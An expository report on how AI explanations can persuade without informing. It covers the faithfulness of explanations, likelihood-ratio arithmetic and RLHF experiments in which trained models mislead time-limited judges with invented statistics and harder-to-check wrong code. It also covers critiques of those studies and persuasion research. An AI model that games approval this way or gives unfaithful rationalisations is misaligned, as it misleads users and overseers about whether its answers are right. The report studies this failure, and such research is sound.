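# AI explanations that persuade people rather than inform them

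## What an explanation is for, and how it can convince without informing

Many AI systems give reasons along with their answers. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) can recommend a treatment or write a proof, then add a paragraph explaining why. Readers use that paragraph to learn what the answer depended on and to decide whether to accept it. The paragraph can persuade them to accept the answer even if it helps them do neither well. Because developers train these systems partly on what people accept, they may be selecting for paragraphs like this.

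In a 2019 chess game against Magnus Carlsen, the five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand moved a pawn to d4. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, ranks a different pawn move, c4, first. It evaluates millions of positions per second and picks the move whose continuations score best. Its output is a move and a score. A club player would be very unlikely to find a move that Anand passed over, and the score does not help the player understand it.

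Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tried to get the missing reasons from language models. For each of 100 positions from master games, they showed a model four boards that Stockfish reached after the better move and four that it reached after a weaker one. The model had to name features present on the good boards and absent from the bad ones. Press and Golubev then tested those features on 24 new boards. Eight of these followed the better move, but a later mistake had lost the advantage.

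A reason like "Black has a pawn on d6" fails this test. It is clear and true, and in one of Press and Golubev's positions it separates the good boards from the bad. But it also holds on the boards where the advantage has gone, so it does little to explain why one side stands better. When Press and Golubev simply asked eight recent models for reasons, the models' average scores ranged from 3.1% to 17.3%. The scoring is strict, since it takes a feature's lowest accuracy across the three kinds of board.

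### Three questions that are easy to run together

In that position Stockfish's first choice is to capture on d4. A reader who is told "capture on d4, because Black has a pawn on d6" can ask whether the answer is correct (is the capture the better move?), whether the statements in the explanation are true (does Black have a pawn on d6?), and whether the explanation gives the actual reason for the answer (did the pawn affect Stockfish's ranking?). Press and Golubev leave the last question aside, since their score measures whether a chess idea picks out favourable positions, not whether the engine used it.

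Each of the three can fail while the other two hold. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test question about a man in his forties with chest pain not typical of heart trouble, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure. Suppose a model answers that he has no heart disease, gives the normal readings as its reason, and would have answered differently had the readings been high. Everything in the explanation is true and it reports what the answer depended on, but the answer could still be wrong, because he may have heart disease despite the normal readings.

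*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an algebraic example of false statements supporting a correct answer. The claim, which is true, is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and states that both factors are nonnegative. That factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the claim does follow from it. A student who reached the conclusion through the wrong factorisation and wrote it down would be honestly reporting a false argument for a true claim.

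The remaining failure is harder to see from the page. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, a dilemma about a car that will kill four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. The numbers were equal, and plenty of people hold that principle. Then the researchers swapped the men and the women, and the model chose to swerve. Nothing in its explanation prepares a reader for that. (Each model answered each question once, so a single flip could be chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on the same question.)

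Mathematical proofs can be checked in a way that answers to moral dilemmas cannot. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a valid proof that the square of a real symmetric matrix never has a negative trace (the sum of its diagonal entries). They asked it to rewrite the proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The resulting code passed the check. But the written proof first changes to a basis in which the matrix is diagonal, while the code skips that step and uses the symmetry of the matrix directly. Both proofs are valid, but the written one does not describe what the computer checked.

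### Descriptive and persuasive, faithful and plausible

The worry that explanations can persuade people without informing them predates chatbots. It comes from research on interpretability, which tries to make the workings of machine-learning models understandable to people. Herman (2017) distinguished descriptive explanations from persuasive ones in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. A descriptive explanation stays as close to the underlying model as its form allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of that closeness to suit the reader's knowledge, preferences and patience. Even cutting a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that a person can follow it counts as persuasive in this sense, so the term is not an accusation.

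Herman worried about how researchers score explanations. People more readily understand and trust an explanation that matches what they already expect, so a user study can reward an explanation for fitting readers' mistaken expectations even when it describes the model less accurately. Researchers then publish and imitate the methods that scored well, and the bias grows without anyone intending it. Herman argued this in a position paper, without an experiment to test it, and suggested producing a descriptive explanation first and adapting it to readers in a separate step, to control the tradeoff between accuracy and readability. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) later applied the distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations to the free text that language models write about their own answers, and observed that people often interpret such text as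 persuasive.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of an explanation. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what the system's answer depended on. It is *plausible* if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful or even true. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a separate text generator that learns from explanations people have written, then writes explanations for another model's decisions. Its text resembles what people write, but nothing ties it to how the model reached its decision. In a courtroom, a judge might read a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take the accompanying text for the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

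They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they would need to know how the model reasoned, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) provide evidence on this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed people answers from DeepSeek R1 and asked whether the accompanying explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Some participants saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it produces before answering. Others saw a justification that a different model had written afterwards. Participants called the trace helpful in 56.5% of responses and the other model's justification helpful in 83%. The trace may not accurately record what drove the answer, but the justification came from a model that had no part in producing that answer.

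An explanation can help people sort right answers from wrong ones without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words its answer supposedly relied on, but actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though every highlight misreports the system's reasoning. A faithful explanation can also fail to help people sort right answers from wrong ones, as the heart patient's case shows.

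Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the process it describes must leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful one. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs, but this doesn't settle what a simplification may leave out.

### What a judge's acceptance is worth

In this report, the *judge* is whoever reads an explanation or argument for an answer and then decides whether to accept that answer. The judge may be a doctor reading a recommendation, a paid rater comparing two chatbot replies, or another AI model.

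Judges also matter because developers train models on their verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs. Asking people about every output would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the original model until its outputs score highly with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an output is correct, whether people with limited time rate it as correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training optimises only the score. If raters fall for confident rhetoric, the reward model's scores will tend to favour rhetoric too. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the same kind of training with an AI model giving the scores, so the AI judge's weaknesses are the ones that matter.

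The obvious thing to measure is the judge's *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. (Wen and colleagues found that it went up after RLHF.) On its own it is not enough, because a judge who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero and is no use to anyone. One has to set it against the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Dividing the acceptance rate for correct answers by the acceptance rate for wrong ones gives the *likelihood ratio*:

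likelihood ratio = P(accept | correct) / P(accept | wrong)

The ratio measures how far a judge's acceptance of an answer should move a reader's opinion. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is correct after the judge accepts it equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio.

Suppose an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The ratio of these acceptance rates is 3, so the odds that an accepted answer is correct are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If more convincing explanations lead the judge to accept 95% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, the ratio drops to about 1.36 and the probability to 58%. At a ratio of 1, the probability would be 50% even after acceptance, so the reader would learn nothing from the judge's decision.

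Out of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the judge used to accept 120 and now accepts 165. Of the 45 additional answers it accepts, 5 are correct and 40 are wrong. A developer who tracked only the acceptance rate would see it rise from 60% to 82.5% and might well consider that an improvement.

The damage is easy to see when the system is right half the time, but harder to see when it is right nine times in ten. In that case, the same change in the judge lowers the probability that an accepted answer is right only from about 96% to about 92%, but it roughly doubles the share of errors among accepted answers, from 3.6% to 7.6%.

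Palod and colleagues provide real figures for the formula. They gave high-school graduates entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, chosen so that few participants could solve them. Each problem came with an AI answer, and exactly half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, while another also saw a one-sided explanation arguing that each answer was correct.

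| Case | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | Probability correct after acceptance, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, before | 90% | 30% | 3.00 | 75% |
| Worked example, after | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 58% |
| Palod and colleagues, answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 53% |
| Palod and colleagues, one-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 56% |

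Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative. That is slightly too strong for these figures, since the ratio rose a little, but it rose from almost nothing and stayed low. People accepted far more of the correct answers, yet the answers they accepted were still correct only a few percentage points more often than chance. Each group made only about 100 judgments on wrong answers, so the rise from 54.2% to 58% amounts to about four judgments and could easily be noise.

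AI judges also need to be tested on both wrong and correct answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tests them on questions about images, using 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. With wrong answers alone, a judge that had become stricter about everything would look like one that had become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

### When the reader cannot redo the work

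Readers can check ordinary advice against other evidence. They can substitute x = 0 into the bad factorisation and see that it fails, look up a source, or ask a colleague. The explanation then mostly shows them where to check, and they have some chance of catching a convincing mistake.

Readers lose much of their ability to check an explanation when the system reasons better than they do. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) quote Anand as saying that people can still disagree with chess engines but "have lost the ability to argue". The researchers also warn that a plausible-sounding description of a strategy can omit details on which the play depends. Expertise helps less than one might hope. Press and Golubev showed fifteen titled players pairs of explanations from the same model. In 60.8% of judgments, the players preferred the explanation that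 had scored better on new boards, but the margin of error just includes the 50% expected by chance. Two players who judged the same pair agreed 63% of the time.

A chess player can test a move by playing it. Mathematicians can also check a result without redoing the work, and a recent case shows that the three questions can have different answers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct but have found it very hard to gain any understanding from it.

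OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that one estimate uses four extra derivatives on paper but five in Lean, and that a later bound has a different form and derivation. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's response that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem has therefore been checked mechanically, but human referees still need to check the statements in the paper. The paper is also not a faithful account of what the computer checked, since the two differ in at least two places.

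Few answers can be checked by a program like Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework underlying particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the 1,147-page proof remains unpublished while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders have only the announcement. A diagnosis or an economic forecast usually comes with an explanation, but no program can certify it. If readers cannot redo the reasoning either, the explanation may be their only evidence, and the value of their acceptance depends on how much more likely they are to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Readers cannot measure this alone, because it requires a set of answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong by other means.

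## How training for approval favours convincing explanations

Developers also have too few answers marked right or wrong when they train a model, so RLHF relies on approval. Wen and colleagues treat correctness, human ratings and the training score as three different rewards, since training could in principle maximise any of them.

The oracle reward reflects whether an answer is correct. Establishing that takes experts with no time limit, often several per answer, which costs far too much for the number of outputs produced in training. The human reward comes from one person working under time pressure. The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute for the human reward, usually a reward model's score.

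During training, correctness matters only as far as it affects the reward model's score. If being right is the easiest way to score well, the model becomes more accurate. If the model can't work out the right answer, or the reward model can't detect it, training can still raise the score through other features of the text.

Some of those features raise the reward model's score but don't persuade people. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier system that learned to write summaries that scored highly on an automatic measure but were barely readable. A developer who reads a few of them will notice. Other features also persuade people. Raters in a hurry take shortcuts, and earlier studies found that they approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering to their own views. When the reward model inherits these weaknesses, developers who spot-check the results may miss the problem because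 the same features can persuade them.

A model can learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses more easily than people's. During training, its new outputs are scored by the reward model rather than by people, so it learns to exploit people only if a trick that raises the score also works on them. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens in practice.

### Choosing among explanations

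A small calculation shows how much selection can do even if no single explanation becomes more deceptive. Suppose a system has settled on an answer and writes several explanations for it. Each explanation of a wrong answer has a 20% chance of being acceptable to the reader, and each explanation of a right answer has a 70% chance. The system shows the one that its reader is likeliest to accept. The reader therefore rejects the answer only if all the explanations would have failed. With *n* tries:

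P(accept | wrong) = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

P(accept | correct) = 1 − 0.3ⁿ

| Tries | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | Probability correct after acceptance, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 4 | 59% | 99% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 16 | 97% | almost 100% | 1.03 | 51% |

The reader judges each explanation as well in the last row as in the first. But most right answers were already accepted on the first try and had little room to gain, so most of the extra acceptance goes to wrong answers. RLHF has a similar effect because it shifts the model towards the kind of text that would have been selected from the 16 explanations, though it does not literally write 16 and discard 15.

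The calculation assumes that each try has an independent 20% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted. In practice, the reader can easily refute some wrong answers, however they are explained. Suppose that half of the wrong answers are like this, while explanations of the other half succeed 40% of the time. The average success rate is still 20%, but after 16 tries the reader accepts only 50% of wrong answers, and the likelihood ratio stops falling at 2. When the reader can check less, there are fewer wrong answers that no explanation can make convincing, so the reader is less protected.

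It also assumes that the system has a perfect model of its reader. If the system chose among its explanations at random, the figures would be the same as for a single try, no matter how many explanations it wrote. Real reward models fall between these extremes, though a bad enough one could pick explanations that readers dislike.

A further assumption is that the system keeps its answer fixed and varies only the explanation. If the system instead draws a new answer each time, is right half the time, and shows a random one of the answer-and-explanation pairs that the reader would accept, correct pairs make up 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or 78%, of the acceptable ones. This share doesn't fall as the number of tries grows, so with enough tries the accuracy of what the system shows rises from 50% to about 78%. Selecting for approval can therefore make a system more accurate when it has right answers to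 offer, but it causes trouble when the system has only better arguments to offer. Much of the dispute about the main experiment on this question is about which of these situations the experiment created.

### A test with human judges

Earlier researchers had mostly studied models that they had prompted or trained to mislead. Wen and colleagues tested whether models would mislead when nobody asked them to, and they describe their work as the first systematic study of that question. They used two tasks whose right answers they could establish independently.

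In the reading task, the model read a long passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then chose between two answers to a question about it and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem. Llama-2-7B did the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder-7B did the programming task. Both are small models with about seven billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first trained both to imitate good examples and then applied RLHF.

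Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kinds of question, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users pick the better of two chatbots' replies. For programming they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they first watched how their evaluators worked and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This crude rule correlated with people's verdicts nearly as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59, against 0.63).

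The judges were 35 experienced English readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. Wen and colleagues had screened out candidates who did badly in a trial round. The readers had three minutes per question and could refer to the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

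| Training run | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

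Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare how convincing the two versions were when they got the same questions wrong. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time. If about half of the answers were right, the judges accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

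Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the run, made more errors after RLHF, so these averages were not produced by a few gullible judges. The judges also tried at least as hard. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Before RLHF, the reading model often invented nonsensical evidence, or began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After RLHF, it still invented evidence, but its arguments were coherent. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and a judge wrote: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." In other cases, it picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, or included a causal step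 that did not follow.

After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to catch. They often passed all three to five tests that a judge wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. They also contained fewer of the obvious slips that judges look for, and they were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but the judge found its fault because the code was tidy enough to follow.

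Wen and colleagues then tested whether a probe, a small classifier that classifies a model's internal activity instead of its text, could do better than the judges. Such probes had scored 99.3% (where 50% is chance) at detecting bad code from a model that researchers had trained to write it when a trigger appeared. On the models from this experiment, the probe did little better than chance. A detector that catches deliberately planted misbehaviour may therefore miss errors that ordinary optimisation has made more convincing.

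In an extra run in the appendix, which comes closest to isolating the cause, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded the models only for being correct. Judges then examined 160 of the original 250 questions per task. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the original rewards. On the reading task the arguments were unconvincing, since the models had not been rewarded for persuading, and judges often chose "unsure". So the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong answers persuasive. But rewarding correctness alone gave judges better answers without explanations that helped them see that the answers were better.

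### What the reward model could not see

Judges had only three or ten minutes, and Wen and colleagues did not test how judges would do with more time or more skill. The results also come from a seven-billion-parameter model, so they are limited evidence about current systems, where the effect could be larger or smaller. A stronger model gets more answers right, so it has less to gain from arguing for wrong ones, but it also argues better.

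The reading task raises a more serious doubt. Wen and colleagues' table of training data lists the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, the two options, the chosen answer and the argument, but not the passage. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and confirmed that neither reward model was given the passage when scoring answers during RLHF. Without the passage, a reward model can't be checking whether an argument is true to the story, only scoring how good it sounds.

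The model in training was not much better placed to answer correctly, because the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, it judged that 86–88% of the cut stories no longer contained enough to settle the question. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of cases. Since the model had almost no way to find the right answer, training could improve only its arguments. In the calculation above, this corresponds to keeping the answer nearly fixed while changing the explanation.

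Chandna and colleagues then repaired the run that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, which required switching to Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts longer texts. They also changed the prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run. When they cut the story again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose. They did not test the new model and the new prompts separately, so it is unclear which of the two stopped accuracy from falling.

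According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that limiting the reward model's information was deliberate, since real raters can't read a long article for every answer either. That defence is reasonable up to a point, because hurried raters do miss things. But the raters in the experiment had the passage and could check a quotation, while the reward model had no text to check it against. A rater's lack of time is also no reason to hide most of the story from the model that has to answer.

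The repaired run undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF, done competently, produces this result, but it doesn't refute all of the original findings. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so they do not know how often people would have accepted the 28% of answers that were still wrong. Those answers could have become more convincing even as the total number of errors fell. Their definition of the failure, a rising score with falling accuracy, is also narrower than what Wen and colleagues reported, which was rising approval with little change in accuracy. Still, a reader would be better off overall with the repaired model, because 72% of the answers they accepted would be right even if they accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate.

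They did not rerun the programming experiment either, but they also found that its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why the programs became harder to read.

The remaining result is narrower than the original headline, but it may be more relevant to readers who cannot check an answer. When training scored arguments on how they sounded rather than on whether they were true, the model learned arguments that also fooled people who had the passage in front of them. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on their users' reactions. They doubt only that the experiment shows how often it happens with paid raters.

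### Selecting for persuasion directly

If approval can diverge from accuracy, selecting only for persuasion should show this most clearly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group.

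One of their methods applies nearly the same selection as the calculation to real conversations. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in the last experiment), and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two open-source Llama models, this method added 2.3 points to an average shift of 7.3. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

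That is much smaller than the jump from 20% to 97%, partly because the calculation's assumptions don't hold. The reward model predicted people's reactions imperfectly, and the candidates were not independent. With commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, selection added only about 0.6 points to a shift of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, so selecting among them makes less difference.

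For comparison, they also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This made the models 4.9 points more accurate but not measurably more persuasive. So persuasion training does not always reduce accuracy, but the methods that made models more persuasive did.

Researchers tested eight strategies for making a model more persuasive. Telling it to argue with facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But with this instruction, only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the others. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had changed the model's training in between, but outsiders don't know how,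 so this comparison cannot show that the company was selecting for persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. Such a system would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16.0%. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about one.

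The evidence suggests that false claims don't persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points but persuasion did not increase, though this test is weak because the change was small. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making more claims, since people respond to the number of claims and a model that makes more of them gets more wrong. A system trained on approval can therefore lose accuracy even if lying is never rewarded, as long as readers don't penalise mistakes.

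*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares newer AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more.

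Much of the difference seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the same debaters, who had by then had eight hours of coaching. Across 13 experimental conditions, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations between averages, and the limit on the AI changed its length and speed along with its claims, so they don't prove that the claims themselves caused the difference.

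The participants' own ratings bear more directly on training. After each conversation, they reported whether their partner had lied or made things up. These reports were almost uncorrelated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If a developer trained a chatbot on ratings like these, the training would barely favour true claims over false ones.

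Persuasive models can still be accurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. But the people the models talked to didn't create that difference, which presumably came from how developers had trained the models for other purposes.

### From political arguments to explanations

The studies of persuasion and the experiment on RLHF point to the same mechanism. A selection process based only on readers' reactions will favour whatever persuades them, including features such as coherent arguments and plentiful detail, which wrong answers can also have. This can happen outside politics too. For example, extra claims that a patient cannot check can make an explanation of a diagnosis more convincing.

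Political positions such as raising a tax cannot be marked right or wrong, so neither Hackenburg study can report a false positive rate or a likelihood ratio, and the size of the effect cannot be compared with that found by Wen and colleagues. A shift of ten points towards a policy may be a mistake or an improvement. The studies can show that the supporting claims got worse, but not that people came to accept more wrong conclusions. The Wen experiment, despite its faults, is still the closer evidence for that.

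The political chatbots were also told to defend an assigned side, whereas a system that explains its answer has usually had some chance to pick the right one. That chance was the difference between the repaired training run and the original. Participants in the political studies had no financial stake in whether what they read was true, while Wen and colleagues paid their judges more for correct verdicts. Most of the persuasion also took place in conversation. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message by the same model, so a paragraph attached to an answer may have less influence than these figures suggest, at least until the reader asks follow-up questions.

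Misleading explanations may be more worrying than political persuasion because people act on them sooner. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on political attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis or merges a faulty program acts on it within days, so the error does harm even if the conviction later fades.

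Fact-checking also misses the failure in the case of the car and the four pedestrians, where the model gave a respectable principle and then dropped it once the men and women changed places. Selection for approval can favour such rationalizations without making any statement in them less accurate, and neither the judges' verdicts in the RLHF experiment nor the fact-checks in the political studies would reveal this.

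## What AI explanations do to readers' decisions

Selection for approval can make explanations more convincing, but the harm depends on what readers do with the answers. Researchers have measured readers' responses in four ways. *Persuasion* is a change in belief, such as how far someone's rating of a claim moves after they read an explanation. *Trust* is self-reported, usually on a numbered scale. *Reliance* is how often readers follow the AI's advice, and *over-reliance* is following it when it is wrong. *Decision accuracy* is how often they end up with the right answer.

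How much people say they trust an AI, how often they follow its advice, and how often they decide correctly can change independently. Someone may call an adviser unreliable and still do what it recommends, or follow an AI more often without being right more often. Some experiments seem to contradict one another only because they measured different things.

### Reasons for believing false headlines

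In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion in an online experiment with 589 participants. Each participant rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then called each statement true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their rating. Some participants saw only this label, while others also saw a reason for it. The main results come from 11,780 ratings of headlines.

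The researchers generated the explanations with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, by giving it a headline and having it complete the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because". They called an explanation deceptive if it argued for the wrong label, whether or not GPT-3 intended to deceive anyone. They then kept the most relevant and least repetitive explanations, so readers saw GPT-3's best output. After checking the explanations' truth and logic by hand, they had 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

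Wrong labels had a large effect even without explanations, raising belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowering belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation moved beliefs by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively, about 30% of the combined effect in each case.

The paper's title refers to a different comparison, between deceptive and honest explanations. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers did not preregister this analysis, and the difference may have a simpler cause than deception being more persuasive. Someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can't raise their rating much when an honest explanation agrees, but can lower it a lot when a deceptive one disagrees. The comparison with bare labels avoids this problem, because readers have the same room to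 change their rating after a wrong label, with or without an explanation.

Danry and colleagues also sorted the explanations by logical validity, meaning whether the reasons given would support the label if they were true. Participants found invalid explanations less credible, which weakened the effect of the deception. The MIT Media Lab, where several of the researchers work, concludes on its page about the study that people should learn to spot bad logic, but the experiment did not test teaching them to do so. Participants who scored higher on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly less affected by wrong AI feedback.

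Being able to spot bad logic also doesn't help readers when an argument is logical but rests on a false premise. Danry and colleagues imagine a chatbot that claims vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. It supports the claim by saying that freeze-drying and chromatography, two real steps in making vaccines, release greenhouse gases. The conclusion would follow if they released enough, so the fault is in the premise, and readers have to know something about vaccine production, or look it up, to find it.

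### Trust in right and wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested whether people trust a wrong answer less than a right one when both come with a good explanation. They showed 205 people 40 multiple-choice exam questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the explanations in styles that varied in reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. The researchers discarded the explanations that an AI judge rated least trustworthy before showing the rest to participants.

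Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. They also said whether the rating came mainly from the explanation, from their own knowledge or from their attitude to AI. Fan and colleagues summarise the ratings with what they call the *trust miscalibration gap*. For a question *q* and an explanation style *s*, it is:

gap(q, s) = average trust in the wrong answer, explained in style s − average trust in the right answer, explained plainly

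A positive gap means that people trust the wrong answer more than the right one. Readers who could tell right answers from wrong ones would produce a large negative gap, so zero is not the goal. At zero, readers trust right and wrong answers equally, so their trust doesn't indicate whether an answer is right.

Average trust was nearly the same for wrong answers (4.53) and right ones (4.59), and the difference could easily be chance. But these averages cover only the ratings that participants attributed to the explanation, about 65% of the total. When participants relied on their own knowledge, their trust averaged 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. People who notice an error will often credit their own knowledge, so the 65% probably contains a disproportionate number of cases in which participants couldn't have noticed one. The near-equal averages describe readers who have only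 the explanation to go on, and they overstate how badly people tell right answers from wrong ones overall.

The results by difficulty and subject support this reading.

| Questions | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Medium | 4.88 | 4.79 |
| Hard | 4.52 | 4.72 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
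| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Politics and history | 4.92 | 3.82 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |

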